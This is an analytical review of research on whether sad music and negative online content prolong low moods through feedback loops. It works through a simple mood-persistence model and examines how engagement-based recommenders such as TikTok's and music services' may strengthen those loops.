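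Kinghorn did not find that negative music lowered the mood of high ruminators significantly more than that of low ruminators, which we would expect if rumination makes sad music harmful. She also did not find that high ruminators chose more negative music when their mood was low, or that they recovered less from low moods. Only one of her models, which also accounted for what people were doing and why they were listening, showed ruminators' moods changing slightly for the worse overall.

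Kinghorn's main result is inconclusive. The estimate was in the direction the experiments would predict, with a p-value of 0.096, so a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in ten if there were no real difference. Taken at face value, the estimate would mean that the music's tone affected the moods of high ruminators several times as much as those of low ruminators. The data are compatible with a difference of that size and also with no difference.

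Her results for listeners in general bear directly on the mood loop, because she measured two of its links in the same people:

- When someone's starting mood was one point lower on a seven-point scale, the music they chose was about 0.18 points more negative.
- When the music was one point more negative, their mood after five minutes was about 0.11 points lower than it would otherwise have been, after adjusting for their starting mood and circumstances.

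Multiplying these gives the strength of the path from low mood, through the choice of music, to lower mood, which is about 0.02 points for each point of starting mood. Over the same five minutes, people who started a point lower than usual recovered by about 0.39 points. Kinghorn did not test the path through music, and neither link has been shown to be causal. But on these figures, the ordinary tendency of moods to recover was nearly twenty times as strong as the path through matching music.

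### Why the experiments and daily life disagree

The small path in Kinghorn's data is an average over ordinary listening, and very little of that listening was by sad people. Participants described their mood as "sad" in 1.8% of reports and "depressed" in 0.7%, or about 31 of 1,236 reports combined, compared with 16.5% for "happy". Rumination does most damage to people who already feel low, so the study had almost no data on the situation in which the experiments found harm, and this alone could explain why the results disagree.

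The freedom to choose probably matters too. Kinghorn's participants played whatever they liked, usually while working, walking or travelling, and gave mood as their main reason for listening in only 11.2% of reports. People who know that a certain song will ruin their evening can avoid it, unless they are in an experiment that asks for that song. If people are good at avoiding such songs, the experiments overstate the harm in daily life, and the remaining harm will fall mostly on people who are bad at avoiding them.

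Having a tendency to ruminate is different from ruminating at a given moment. Kinghorn points out that a person who tends to ruminate can still find music a good distraction from it. The weak correlations in Garrido and colleagues' survey support her point. Asking people whether they had been dwelling on something during the last few songs would be a better test than asking how they usually are.

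Five minutes may also be too short. In interviews that Kinghorn cites, adolescents said that some music made them feel worse at first, but that they believed it would help eventually. If they are right, a drop in mood after five minutes could be the start of consolation, but it could equally be the start of an hour of brooding. A study that stops at five minutes could not distinguish the two. Of the studies so far, only the four-week experiment, which was small, could have detected the difference.

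Kinghorn's study probably understates the effect of sad music on sad people, while the experiments probably overstate how often people listen to the most harmful kinds. The studies agree that sad or negative music tends to leave listeners in general feeling a little worse in the short run, as Yoon also found. It is still unclear whether, in everyday life, it worsens ruminators' moods more than other people's.

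### Back to neutral

*Personal Music Listening* (Randall and Rickard, 2017) used the same app with 195 people and found that listening generally went with a return towards a neutral mood. Low moods tended to improve, and high moods tended to come down. Choosing music that matched the mood worked against this return, so sad music may keep a sad listener sad without making her sadder.

Even if sad music only kept a low mood from lifting, it would prolong that mood, which is one of the two ways a mood loop could do harm. A study that looked only for falling moods would miss this effect. It would also need to test whether the listener's mood recovers more slowly than it would have with other music or none.

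That comparison is hard to make because moods drift back towards their usual level. If someone rates her mood when it is particularly low, her next rating will probably be higher whether or not she listened to music. Without matching ratings from times when she wasn't listening, nobody can tell how much of the recovery the music caused.

The same problem affects an otherwise encouraging result that Randall, Baltazar and Saarikallio (2023) report in *Success in reaching affect self-regulation goals through everyday music listening*. They followed 205 adolescents and 88 adults in Finland for a week and asked what emotional goal, if any, participants had each time they listened to music. They then checked whether mood had moved toward that goal after five minutes. If the goal was to feel better, for example, success meant a more positive mood rating.

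Adolescents reached their goals 42% of the time and adults 48%. Mood moved the wrong way in only 16% of cases for adolescents and 19% for adults, and in most of the remaining cases it changed little. Among adults who listened mainly to feel better, 76% did and 9% felt worse. Among adolescents with the same aim, 45% felt better and 6% felt worse.

People who started in a worse mood were more likely to reach their goals, and this was the strongest predictor in the combined analysis. Some of this must reflect moods returning to normal on their own, and people who start low also have more room to improve. The researchers asked about goals after the five minutes, so people whose mood had lifted may have decided afterwards that this had been their goal. Anxious adults were an exception and, on average, moved slightly away from their goals, although there were few such cases.

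Among people in the study who wanted to feel better, how positive the music was made no significant difference to whether they succeeded. They did better when the music was familiar and when they paid attention to it. This goes against the idea that a service could help people in low moods by playing them cheerful songs. But sadness was again too rare to be among the ten most common starting moods, which included tiredness, boredom and annoyance, so the result may not hold for someone going through a break-up.

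### How much depends on the person

Randall and colleagues also found that stable differences between people explained only about 6% of the variation in whether music helped, with the rest coming from differences between occasions. They conclude that a listener's traits matter very little, and they question earlier research that used traits such as rumination to explain music's effects.

Their figure counts against the idea that music is generally good for some people and bad for others. It is weaker evidence against a role for rumination, which the study did not measure. A ruminator who does badly with sad songs but as well as anyone with other music would have a fairly normal average, and most of the harm would show up as variation between occasions.

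A newer study seems at first to support the same conclusion. Wang, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Music listening patterns and their associations with mood regulation, emotional processing*, asked 124 university students to record their mood before and after listening over two weeks. They report that 6.25% of the variation in mood change came from differences between people. This figure is a mistake. They calculated an intraclass correlation, which is the variance between people divided by the total variance:

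0.40 / (0.40 + 1.22) ≈ 0.25

That figure is already a share, so the answer is 25%. Wang and colleagues wrongly say it must be squared first. With the error corrected, stable differences between people mattered considerably more in their data than in the Finnish study. The paper also gives two totals for listening episodes (5,448 in the abstract and 5,024 in the results), so none of its numbers deserves much weight.

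The study is still of interest because it recorded who or what had picked the music. Students' own playlists supplied 45% of episodes and algorithmic recommendations 25%, together making 1,256 episodes with mood ratings before and after listening. Wang and colleagues do not report how mood changed after recommended music compared with music that students picked themselves. They found that mood improved more when the choice was more deliberate, but this does not necessarily count against recommendations, because a person can deliberately put on a recommended playlist or let her own run on without thinking about it.

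The study also provides little evidence about sad songs. It recorded genre, tempo and whether there were lyrics, but not how sad the music was, and it excluded students in treatment for serious mental health conditions.

### What separates consolation from rumination

One way to tell the cases apart is by the listener's purpose. *Maladaptive and adaptive emotion regulation through music* (Carlson, Saarikallio and colleagues, 2015) describes two uses that look the same from outside, because in both a person in a bad mood plays music that matches it. In *solace* the music comforts her, while in *discharge* it lets her express the feeling, as when someone plays angry music to vent. Among 123 adults in the Helsinki area, those who used music more for discharge were more anxious and neurotic, especially the men.

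This fits the idea that venting can turn into rumination, but anxious people also have more to vent. The distinction also doesn't help much before the outcome is known, because listening counts as solace only if it comforts the listener. The break-up listener might put on a ballad for solace and end up in tears over old photographs instead.

People's stated reasons for listening to music may not separate healthy from unhealthy listeners very well either. Kinghorn describes a survey of 77 adults by Sakka and Juslin (2018) in which depressed and non-depressed people reported using music in much the same ways, most commonly for discharge. In *How mentally well and unwell international students in the UK use music*, Ng found that students with good and poor well-being gave similar ratings to the uses that mattered most in three imagined situations. Neither result shows that music helped both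 groups equally.

Song lyrics may be even less informative about whether music helps a sad listener. Garrido and colleagues asked each person to name a song they would play when sad, and used software to count certain kinds of words in the lyrics. The share of words expressing negative emotion had almost no relation to whether people said their music helped when they were sad (r = −0.05), and the same was true of words about the past. Lyrics with more "I" words were associated with slightly worse effects (r = −0.11). Ruminating with music was more strongly associated with worse effects (r = −0.30), although it too leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. Counting words is a crude measure, since "I'm not crying" scores as negative, but the result suggests that a list of the saddest songs would not also be a list of the most harmful ones.

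The evidence of harm is most consistent for people who already feel low, play a song that brings back painful memories, dwell on them, and keep playing similar songs. When McFerran and Saarikallio interviewed 40 people aged 13 to 19, some said that they used music to fuel this kind of dwelling, often while withdrawing from other people, and that it could make a bad mood stronger or longer. According to Kinghorn, these adolescents tended to be the ones with poorer mental health. Consolation is harder to establish, partly because researchers have put much more effort into measuring whether people get worse.

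One experiment suggests that the difference may show in what people play next. Kinghorn reports that Chen, Zhou and Bryant (2007) put 252 people in a sad or neutral mood, then let them choose among sad and joyful songs for eight minutes. Among the people made sad, ruminators and non-ruminators divided their time similarly for the first few minutes. After about four minutes, the non-ruminators began to favour the joyful songs, while the ruminators' choices changed little.

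The experiment covered only eight minutes in a laboratory, and nobody seems to have checked whether the same thing happens at home over a month of evenings. If it does, whether the break-up listener moves on from sad songs would be more informative than whether she plays them. But people in the experiment had to pick their own songs. On a streaming service that queues the next ballad automatically, a listener who is ready for something else has to act to get it.

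## How mood and chosen content can reinforce each other

A feedback loop between mood and content can deepen a low mood or only slow recovery from it, depending on how strongly the two affect each other and how fast moods fade by themselves.

### A simple model

Suppose the break-up listener's mood this evening is some number of points below her usual level. In a simple model, her mood tomorrow depends on three quantities:

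- *a* is persistence, the share of tonight's low mood that would remain tomorrow if she played her usual mix of music.
- *k* is how strongly mood steers content. For each point her mood is below normal, she plays music that is *k* points sadder than usual.
- *b* is what sad content does to mood. Each extra point of sadness in the music lowers tomorrow's mood by *b* points.

The part that persists by itself is *a* times the present low mood, and the music adds *b* times *k* times the present low mood. Together:

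next low mood = (a + b·k) × present low mood

The values *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3 are invented for illustration. If her mood had no influence on her music (*k* = 0), 60% of the low mood would remain after each step. At *k* = 0.5 the share is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75, and at *k* = 1 it is 0.9. The half-life, the number of steps the low mood takes to halve, is log 0.5 / log(a + b·k).

| Effect of sad content (*b*) | Matching (*k*) | Share left after one step | Half-life in steps | Left after 7 steps, starting 10 points low |
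|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.90 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 | under 0.1 |
| −0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.6 | under 0.1 |

Her mood recovers in every row. It would deepen only if *a* + *b·k* were above 1, which requires *k* to be above 1.33 when *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3. So a loop can greatly prolong a low mood without becoming a spiral. At *k* = 1, she is still nearly five points down after a week, when she would otherwise have been almost back to normal.

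New setbacks make this worse. If something lowers her mood by one point each day, such as a photograph of her former partner with someone else, her mood settles at 1 / (1 − (a + b·k)) points below normal. That is 2.5 points without the loop and 10 points at *k* = 1. Someone tracking her mood from day to day would see it holding steady, even though the loop was keeping it four times as far below normal.

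If sad songs console her, *b* is negative, and closer matching speeds up her recovery. Whether matching is harmful therefore depends on the sign of *b*. If she instead plays cheerful music to lift a low mood, *k* is negative. Avoiding sad songs this way helps if they lower her mood, but would slow her recovery if they console her.

An experiment on sad music suggests that the slower kind of loop may occur. According to *The effects of emotionally congruent sad music listening in young adults*, sad music did not make sad people sadder, even those who tend to ruminate, but it seemed to slow their recovery when they had not chosen it themselves. In the equation, *b* would be positive for music that somebody else chose, and *a* + *b·k* would still be below 1.

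Young people have described both signs of *b* on social media. One 19-year-old interviewed for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* said that when she felt low, she would pause on a few videos that reflected her mood, "and then it just spirals". Other content comforted participants and strengthened their sense of belonging. These accounts make both kinds of loop plausible, but people may say "spiral" when their mood stays low without getting worse.

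The equation also treats *k* as fixed, which is probably wrong over a whole evening. *Balancing media selections over time* proposes that people get less satisfaction from the same kind of content each time they choose it, until another motive becomes stronger. If this applies to ballads, *k* falls as the evening goes on and the loop weakens. The experiment in which ruminators kept playing sad songs while others moved on to joyful ones suggests that repetition may weaken the loop less for some people.

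### Measured values

Psychologists call the persistence of feelings emotional inertia. They usually measure it by repeatedly asking people how they feel and calculating how well each rating predicts the next. *Overnight negative emotion inertia is moderated by evening cortisol levels* notes that these estimates are positive over intervals from seconds to days and vary between people. *Get Over It!* explains that people with higher inertia take longer to recover after something upsets them. In *Daily emotional inertia and long-term subjective well-being among people living with HIV*, the average carry-over of negative emotion from one day to the next was 0.45, so an unusually bad mood would halve in slightly less than a day.

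The number these studies measure is closer to *a* + *b·k* than to *a* alone. People keep choosing music, programmes and web pages between ratings, so the estimate already includes any loop between their mood and the content they choose.

*What happens at night?* reports that several studies, though not all, have linked rumination and depression to more persistent negative feelings. People who ruminate may stay in a bad mood longer because they choose content that prolongs it, or because they brood just as much without any content. Researchers can separate these explanations only if they also record what people consume.

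Kinghorn did record it, so her results on everyday music listening can go into the equation. After five minutes, about 61% of a listener's departure from their usual mood remained, and choosing music that matched the mood would account for only 2 percentage points of that. The departure would halve in about 7.1 minutes with this effect and 6.6 minutes without it.

But a low mood after a break-up lasts much longer than seven minutes. Kinghorn's listeners were mostly having small ups and downs, and phone ratings are noisy, so mood often seems to recover right after an unusually low rating. If 0.95 of a more lasting mood remained after each five minutes, adding the same 0.02 would raise its half-life from 68 minutes to 114. A weak link can matter a good deal when a mood fades slowly, so the fast average recovery in Kinghorn's data is less reassuring than it first seems.

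*Perceptions of Stress and Mood Associated With Listening to Music* (Feneberg, Stijovic and colleagues, 2023) is a larger study that covers longer intervals. It followed 711 adults in Austria and Italy for a week during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Five times a day, participants rated their mood and reported any music they had deliberately listened to since the last time. When the music was 10 points happier than a person's own average, on a scale from 0 to 100, their next mood rating was about 0.8 points higher than their previous mood and other circumstances would predict. Sadder music correspondingly preceded slightly worse moods, which is the harmful sign of *b*.

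However, moods were also 1.9 points higher after listening to music than after not listening. The music would have to be about 24 points sadder than usual to cancel that advantage. This comparison is rough, because the two estimates come from separate analyses and people may listen more when their day is going well. Still, a sad song could be worse for someone than a happy song but better than silence. The sign of *b* then depends on what she would have been doing instead.

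### Negative web pages

The most direct test of the whole loop comes from web browsing. Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, began with two studies of what people chose to read. In study 1, 287 people browsed for 20 minutes a day over five days and then submitted their browsing history. In study 2, 447 people browsed once for 30 minutes. Software used a standard word list to calculate the share of strongly negative words, such as "despise" and "danger", on each page.

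People who read more negative pages reported more symptoms on questionnaires covering depression, anxiety, compulsive behaviour and other mental health problems. The correlations were consistent but weak, at 0.127 in study 1 and 0.138 in study 2, which leaves about 98% of the variation in symptoms unexplained. The share of positive words had no consistent relation to symptoms.

Many participants also rated their mood before and after browsing, which allowed Kelly and Sharot to estimate both links:

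| Link | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better mood before browsing → negativity of pages (*k*) | −0.082 | −0.097 |
| Negativity of pages → mood afterwards (*b*) | −0.044 | −0.093 |

People in worse moods read more negative pages, and people who read more negative pages felt worse afterwards than their earlier mood would predict. Together, these links could form a harmful loop, but the evidence for the first is fragile, with p-values of 0.048 and 0.049.

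If we read the coefficients in standard deviations and multiply them, *b·k* is about 0.004 in study 1 and 0.009 in study 2. Adding either to a persistence of 0.6 would make almost no difference. These are only rough estimates, partly because study 2 had a single session per person, so its figures compare different people, whereas *k* and *b* describe what happens to one person as her mood changes.

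Correlations like these could also arise if mood and content did not reinforce each other. Losing a job, for example, could lead someone to feel low, spend the evening reading about redundancy, and still feel low afterwards. Kelly and Sharot therefore ran an experiment (study 3), and later tested labels that warn people how a page may make them feel.

In study 3, 55 people read two pages drawn from a pool of six very negative ones, and 47 people read two drawn from six neutral ones. The negative pages lowered mood, with a regression coefficient of −0.503 after adjusting for mood beforehand, or apparently about half a standard deviation. (The paper also prints adjusted averages for the two groups, but their signs imply the opposite result, and the standard error does not match the test statistic. The text and the regression agree that mood fell.)

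Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes. Strongly negative words made up about 3.4% of the words on pages chosen by the group that had read negative pages, compared with 2.6% for the other group, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations.

The experiment is good evidence that very negative pages can lower mood for a short time. It is weaker evidence that the lower mood caused the later browsing, because the pages could have affected that browsing directly. For example, a person who has just read about a murder trial may look up the verdict out of curiosity. Kelly and Sharot's main analysis did not test whether the people whose moods fell most later read the most negative pages.

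The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. If mood explained all of it, a half-standard-deviation drop in mood made browsing 0.44 standard deviations more negative, so *k* would be nearly 0.9. That is about ten times the estimates from ordinary browsing in studies 1 and 2. Noisy mood ratings could have made the earlier estimates too low, but much of the effect in study 3 was probably not caused by the change in mood. A better test would lower people's moods another way, such as asking them to recall a sad memory, and then record what they read.

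The groups may also have differed for other reasons, because Kelly and Sharot did not randomly assign people to them. They recruited both groups with identical advertisements, within 35 minutes of each other, which should have made them similar. But they then excluded 37 of the 139 participants for submitting too little text. If negative pages made some people give up browsing early, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

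Kelly and Sharot conclude that low mood leads to more negative browsing, which leads to worse mood "and so on". Study 3 followed people for only one round and did not measure whether the second batch of pages lowered their mood again or how long the first drop lasted. Its main findings would be consistent with both a loop that adds 0.01 to persistence and one that adds 0.3.

### A year of phone screens

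A year-long study gives a better idea of whether such effects last. For *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms*, Kelly, Chi and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million screenshots from the phones of 145 adults, one every five seconds while the phone was in use. A computer vision model scored each screenshot for valence and arousal. Participants completed questionnaires on depression and anxiety every two weeks, about 24 times each.

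The researchers analyzed differences between people separately from within-person effects, which are links between changes in one person over time. When a person's screen content was one standard deviation more negative than their own norm, their next depression score was an average of 0.36 points higher on a 0-to-60 scale. This is a small change, given that the average score was 14. How positive or negative the content was did not by itself predict anxiety.

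People who generally saw more negative content on their screens were not significantly more depressed than others. Kelly and colleagues take this to mean that a person's usual content matters less than departures from it. But their estimate of the difference between people was very imprecise. A sample of 145 is also usually too small to detect correlations as weak as those Kelly and Sharot found, so the two studies do not really conflict.

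The within-person effect varied so much that the average describes few people well. Its standard deviation across people was 1.74, almost five times the average effect. If individual effects follow a normal distribution, as the statistical model assumes, about 42% of people had the opposite pattern, with lower depression scores after more negative content. Some of those people may have found comfort in it. Others may have chosen more negative content, such as the news, when they felt strong enough for it.

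The order of events is also uncertain, because the depression questionnaire asks about symptoms over the past week or so and the analysis did not adjust for the person's previous score. Someone could have a bad few days, look at gloomier content as a result, and then report those days on the next questionnaire. This would produce the same association even if the content had no effect on their mood, so the study is consistent with either a loop or a one-way effect of low mood on what people look at.

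Kelly and colleagues say it is still an open question whether these loops run over minutes and hours or build up over weeks. This matters for the equation because the same *b* and *k* would do far more damage if they applied every hour rather than every fortnight.

### From pages and screens to songs

In the screenshot study, the link between negative content and depression was strongest when the content was also low in arousal. The estimated effect of negative content was 0.52 points on days when content was one standard deviation calmer than usual, compared with 0.20 on days when it was one standard deviation more exciting. This result seems to apply to sad music, most of which is also negative and low in arousal, but it does not show that sad songs are the riskiest kind.

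But the scores describe only what was on the screen. If the break-up listener plays a ballad, the study records the album cover, or nothing if she locks her phone. It therefore can't show whether calm, sad sounds have the same effect as calm, gloomy images. The computer vision model scores faces, scenes and objects, so it could also miss the meaning of a cruel text message. Its valence scores agreed only moderately with people's judgements of screenshots (0.40, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

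The web studies have a different problem, because negative words and sad music are negative in different ways. A page full of words like "danger" usually describes something bad, and few people read it for pleasure. Many people do enjoy sad music, and *The pleasures of sad music* reviews evidence that this depends on personality, mood and social setting as well as on the music. Garrido and colleagues found almost no relation between the number of negative words in a song's lyrics and whether people said the song helped them. So *b* could well be positive for alarming web pages and negative for some people's favourite sad songs.

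People also read negative pages for reasons that rarely apply to songs. A worrying article about a symptom or a war can leave readers with questions that only other worrying articles will answer. A song the listener has known for years does not raise new questions like these. If curiosity explains much of the browsing in study 3, negative songs may be less likely than negative pages to lead people to more of the same.

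Other differences could make a loop stronger for music. Few people read the same article every night for a month, but the break-up listener can play the same album that often. A song can bring back memories of the relationship, while a news story about a stranger's misfortune may not. She can also listen while she washes up or lies in bed, so she may hear hours of music in an evening. She may pay it little attention for much of that time, which could reduce its effect or leave her free to brood.

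The methods carry over better than the results. Researchers could compare each listener with her own norm, estimate *b* separately for different people, and measure mood often enough to see whether mood or listening changed first. Roughly suitable data are starting to appear. *The BEATS Dataset* (2026) combines automatic logs of what participants played on Spotify with measures of mood, stress and depressive symptoms taken at the start and end of the study. These data could show whether people whose listening became sadder ended up more depressed. Tracking the loop itself would also require repeated mood ratings during the study, ideally from people who were already feeling low.

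## What an engagement-optimizing recommender adds to the loop

A mood loop can form without a recommender, but a recommender could strengthen it by supplying more sad songs than the person would have picked, or weaken it by mixing in songs they would not have thought of. Most recommenders learn from engagement, so their effect depends a lot on how a low mood changes what people play and skip.

### How finished songs bring more sad songs

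Suppose a service starts by giving the break-up listener equal numbers of sad songs and other songs. She finishes 80% of the sad ones and 60% of the others. The service counts a finished song as approval and sets the next evening's mix in proportion to how many songs of each kind she finished. The odds of a sad song then change every evening:

next odds = present odds × 0.8 / 0.6

The share of sad songs rises from 50% to 57% after one evening, 70% after three and 88% after seven. She finished most of the other songs too, but repeating the rule turns a moderate difference in how often she finishes each kind into a selection of mostly sad songs. The rule doesn't refer to mood, and it would favor jazz in the same way for someone who finished jazz songs more often than rock songs.

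The share of sad songs does not fall just because she feels better. If she starts finishing 80% of both sad songs and other songs, the fraction becomes 1 and the sad share stays at 88%. It falls only once she finishes sad songs *less* often than other songs. In the loop equation, the sadness of her music depended on her present mood. A recommender that learns from past plays makes it depend on her earlier moods too, so she can keep getting sad songs after her mood has improved.

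By the end of the week, only two or three songs in twenty are not sad, so the service has few chances to find other music she would like.

A simulation in *Affective Music Recommendation*, by Chan, Bannister and colleagues (2026), shows how far this narrowing can go. The researchers work on a wellness app that plays music to help people relax, sleep or concentrate. Their simulated recommender, which always picked the song with the highest predicted response, used only about 0.2% of the catalogue (roughly 14 of 6,988 songs), while picking at random used 29%. The recommender was maximising predicted mood rather than plays, so the same narrowing can arise in any system that always plays its best guess, even if it doesn't optimise for engagement.

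Recommendations on large services are unlikely to narrow this much. Twenty songs an evening for a month would make up only 7% of the 8,192 past events that Yandex Music's newer model can take as input. Unless the model gives recent plays much more weight, years of varied listening should therefore counteract a month of ballads, though a new user has no such history.

A system that does represent mood may offer sad songs even sooner. *Words to Waves* (2025) describes a prototype that converts what a user writes into valence and arousal scores, then looks for songs with the closest scores. For the sentence "I feel numb, like everything has lost meaning", it predicted low valence and low arousal and chose songs to match. *Flow Moods* (2022) describes Deezer's mood picker, which offers both "Melancholy" and "Chill", so the service can at least distinguish a request for one from a request for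 the other.

### When engagement misreads what people want

A finished song shows that the listener kept listening, but not that she was glad she did. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, though the guest may want it taken away.

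In their model, a user has both impulses and considered preferences, and the considered preferences are the ones that count. Four quantities determine what happens in a session:

- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the user still wants more on reflection.
- *p* is the chance that an item draws the user on to the next one by impulse, even if they have had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.
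- *v* is the average value of an item while the user still wants more.
- *W* is the value of what the user would otherwise be doing.

If the user takes part at all, the averages are:

items consumed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p·W / (1 − p)

In each formula, the part with *q* covers the items the user wants on reflection, and the part with *p* covers the items they consume after they have had enough. The user loses *W* with each of those extra items, because they could be doing something else.

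The numbers below are invented, with *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

| What the service plays | *p* | *q* | Songs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Songs that hold her interest longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |
| Songs that are more moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Songs that are slightly more moreish still | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |

Two of these changes raise the session from 10 songs to 14. One makes the listener better off and the other removes most of her benefit, but a platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If *p* rises above 0.83, she expects listening to leave her worse off and stops using the service. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit. The platform would see engagement climb steadily until the user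 suddenly quit.

They do not conclude that engagement is always misleading. A song may make someone want another because it is good. If content that makes users want more is also more valuable to them, engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point, after which benefit falls while engagement keeps rising.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make its users as well off as possible but can observe only their behaviour, so the argument does not depend on the platform being greedy. Most music services are in a similar position. According to Chan and colleagues, none of the large services offering music for relaxation or sleep seems to collect self-reported mood ratings on a scale comparable to its audience.

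With autoplay, music may continue without even an impulse from the listener. In music therapy, patients often nominate songs they like, and the therapist checks that these suit the goals of treatment. *Biological principles for music and mental health* warns that patients' preferences can conflict with those goals, for example when a depressed patient prefers music that maintains their sadness. A recommender also learns what people like, but nobody checks for this conflict.

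The model leaves out mood, though, which is a large gap in an account of mood loops. The value of the content stays the same however the user feels, and the platform does not change what it serves in response to the session. The model also assumes that people correctly foresee what they will get from a session and stay away if it is not worthwhile. On that assumption, if the break-up listener returns every evening for a month, she must be getting something out of it.

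Project MYST, an internal study by Meta with the University of Chicago, found that young people going through stressful events were more likely to have trouble moderating their social media use, according to trial testimony reported by The American Bazaar. If the same is true of music, engagement is a worse guide to what people want when a mood loop is most likely.

A person can also end up in a worse mood without acting against her considered preferences. She may be glad, on reflection, to have spent an evening crying over an old album. Her engagement would then reflect what she wanted, even though the music made her sadder.

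In a simulation, Chan and colleagues trained a music recommender to raise predicted valence and arousal, giving no weight to engagement. Compared with an imitation of the company's existing system, it raised predicted valence by 4.0% and lowered predicted engagement by 5.2%. The best songs for mood were apparently not quite the ones people would play longest. But the researchers used the same model to train and judge the recommender, which they acknowledge may have inflated the gains. Raising arousal is also the wrong goal for someone who wants to calm down.

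### An audit of TikTok

The best recent evidence on how quickly a recommender responds to signs of distress comes from TikTok. For *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 new accounts from January 1 to 7, 2026, and collected 8,727 videos recommended on the "For You" page.

On the first day, each account made two searches and watched seven videos after each. Half the accounts expressed distress, with searches such as "I feel depressed and lonely". The other half looked for help, with the searches "depression help" and "mental health advice". After that, the accounts scrolled through about 40 recommended videos a day. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each video was about mental health, and software used this judgement to decide how long to watch:

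- *Engaged* accounts watched mental health videos for 25 seconds beyond a minimum of about seven seconds, and skipped other videos after the minimum.
- *Avoidant* accounts did the reverse.
- *Passive* accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds.

The accounts never liked a video or followed anyone, so after the searches, TikTok had little besides watch time to go on.

| Behaviour | Mental health videos as a share of the feed |
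|---|---|
| Engaged | about 45% |
| Passive | 16–20% |
| Avoidant | 11–13% |

All the accounts saw similar amounts of mental health content on the first day. For the engaged accounts, the share climbed over several days and then levelled off below 100%, at least within the first week. For the others, it fell sharply on the second day and stayed low.

The wording of the first searches mainly changed the mix of mental health content and had little effect on the amount. Engaged accounts whose searches expressed distress received more potentially harmful videos than supportive ones, while those whose searches asked for help received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones. Potentially harmful videos kept appearing for every type of account, including those that avoided the topic. Jamie and colleagues defined harm broadly. The largest categories were self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity",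 and suicide and self-harm were somewhat less common.

The researchers conclude that TikTok treats distress and help-seeking as broadly the same interest. This is slightly too strong, since searching for help did affect the mix of videos, but it clearly did not keep the harmful ones out.

The gap between engaged and other accounts is the most convincing result, because it is large and the accounts differed only in what they watched. The researchers also say that a single day's searching has a lasting effect on the feed, since mental health videos never disappeared from the avoidant and passive accounts. That is harder to establish, because every account had searched for the topic and there was none to compare them with. TikTok may show new users a fair amount of mental health content anyway, especially as the definition included coping strategies and general psychological well-being.

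The figures for harmful videos are less reliable than those for mental health videos, because the classifier's F1 score was 64.52% for harmful content and 77.42% for mental health content. F1 combines the share of flagged videos that belong in the category with the share of videos in the category that the classifier flags. If those two shares were equal, about a third of the videos flagged as harmful would be harmless, and the classifier would miss about a third of the harmful ones. The scores are also rough, because they come from one person's labels for 100 videos, only some of which were about mental health.

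Jamie and colleagues point out that classification errors should matter less when comparing conditions, as long as the error rates are similar. But the rates may differ between the distress and help-seeking conditions. The classifier labeled videos as harmful or supportive based on their text, so it could easily mislabel a sad but comforting video as harmful, and searches expressing distress probably lead to more of these videos.

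The accounts had no moods, so the audit could not test whether the videos would make anyone feel worse. It is evidence for only one part of the loop, the recommender's response to what someone watches.

### Do scripted accounts exaggerate?

Scripted accounts may see more of this content than real people do. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) address a similar puzzle about political videos in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*. Automated audits of YouTube had found that following its recommendations led to increasingly extreme content, but studies of real people's browsing found that recommendations were not the main route to it.

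To explain this, the researchers simulated 600 users and 600 items on five political topics ranging from far left to far right. The extreme topics appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender suggested 20 items at a time, choosing ones that similar users had consumed.

Some users chose at random from what the recommender offered, much as a simple bot would. When they started with one far-right item, the far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. Users who chose according to their preferences consumed, on average, less extreme content than if they had picked freely from the whole catalogue, because the recommender learned that most of them did not want it.

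The TikTok accounts did not choose at random, so the objection does not apply to them directly. But the engaged accounts stuck to one topic more consistently than almost any real person would. Someone who watches a few videos about loneliness will probably also stop for football or cooking, and each of those pauses shifts the feed towards other topics. The 45% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for a lonely person's typical feed.

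The simulation is less reassuring about sad music than about political extremism, because few people want far-right videos but many want sad songs, especially when they are sad. A recommender that gives people what they want would therefore give the break-up listener plenty of ballads. This would not count as amplification in the simulation, which measures amplification against the user's own preferences.

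Kleinberg and colleagues' argument applies if the listener finishes the ballads on impulse, because a model that infers her preferences from her choices will treat the impulse as what she wants. The simulation also keeps preferences fixed, while in a mood loop the content changes what the person wants next. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues present their model as a possible explanation of conflicting findings, not as a realistic account of YouTube, and they tried only one set of parameters.

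Their explanation also relies on people steering the recommender through their choices, which may be difficult. Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, held design workshops with 21 social media users who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants struggled to connect what they did on a platform with how their feed changed and how they then felt. The group was small and recruited to discuss this subject, so the study cannot show how common the difficulty is. Still, someone who cannot tell which of her actions filled her feed with sad videos will find it hard to reverse the change.

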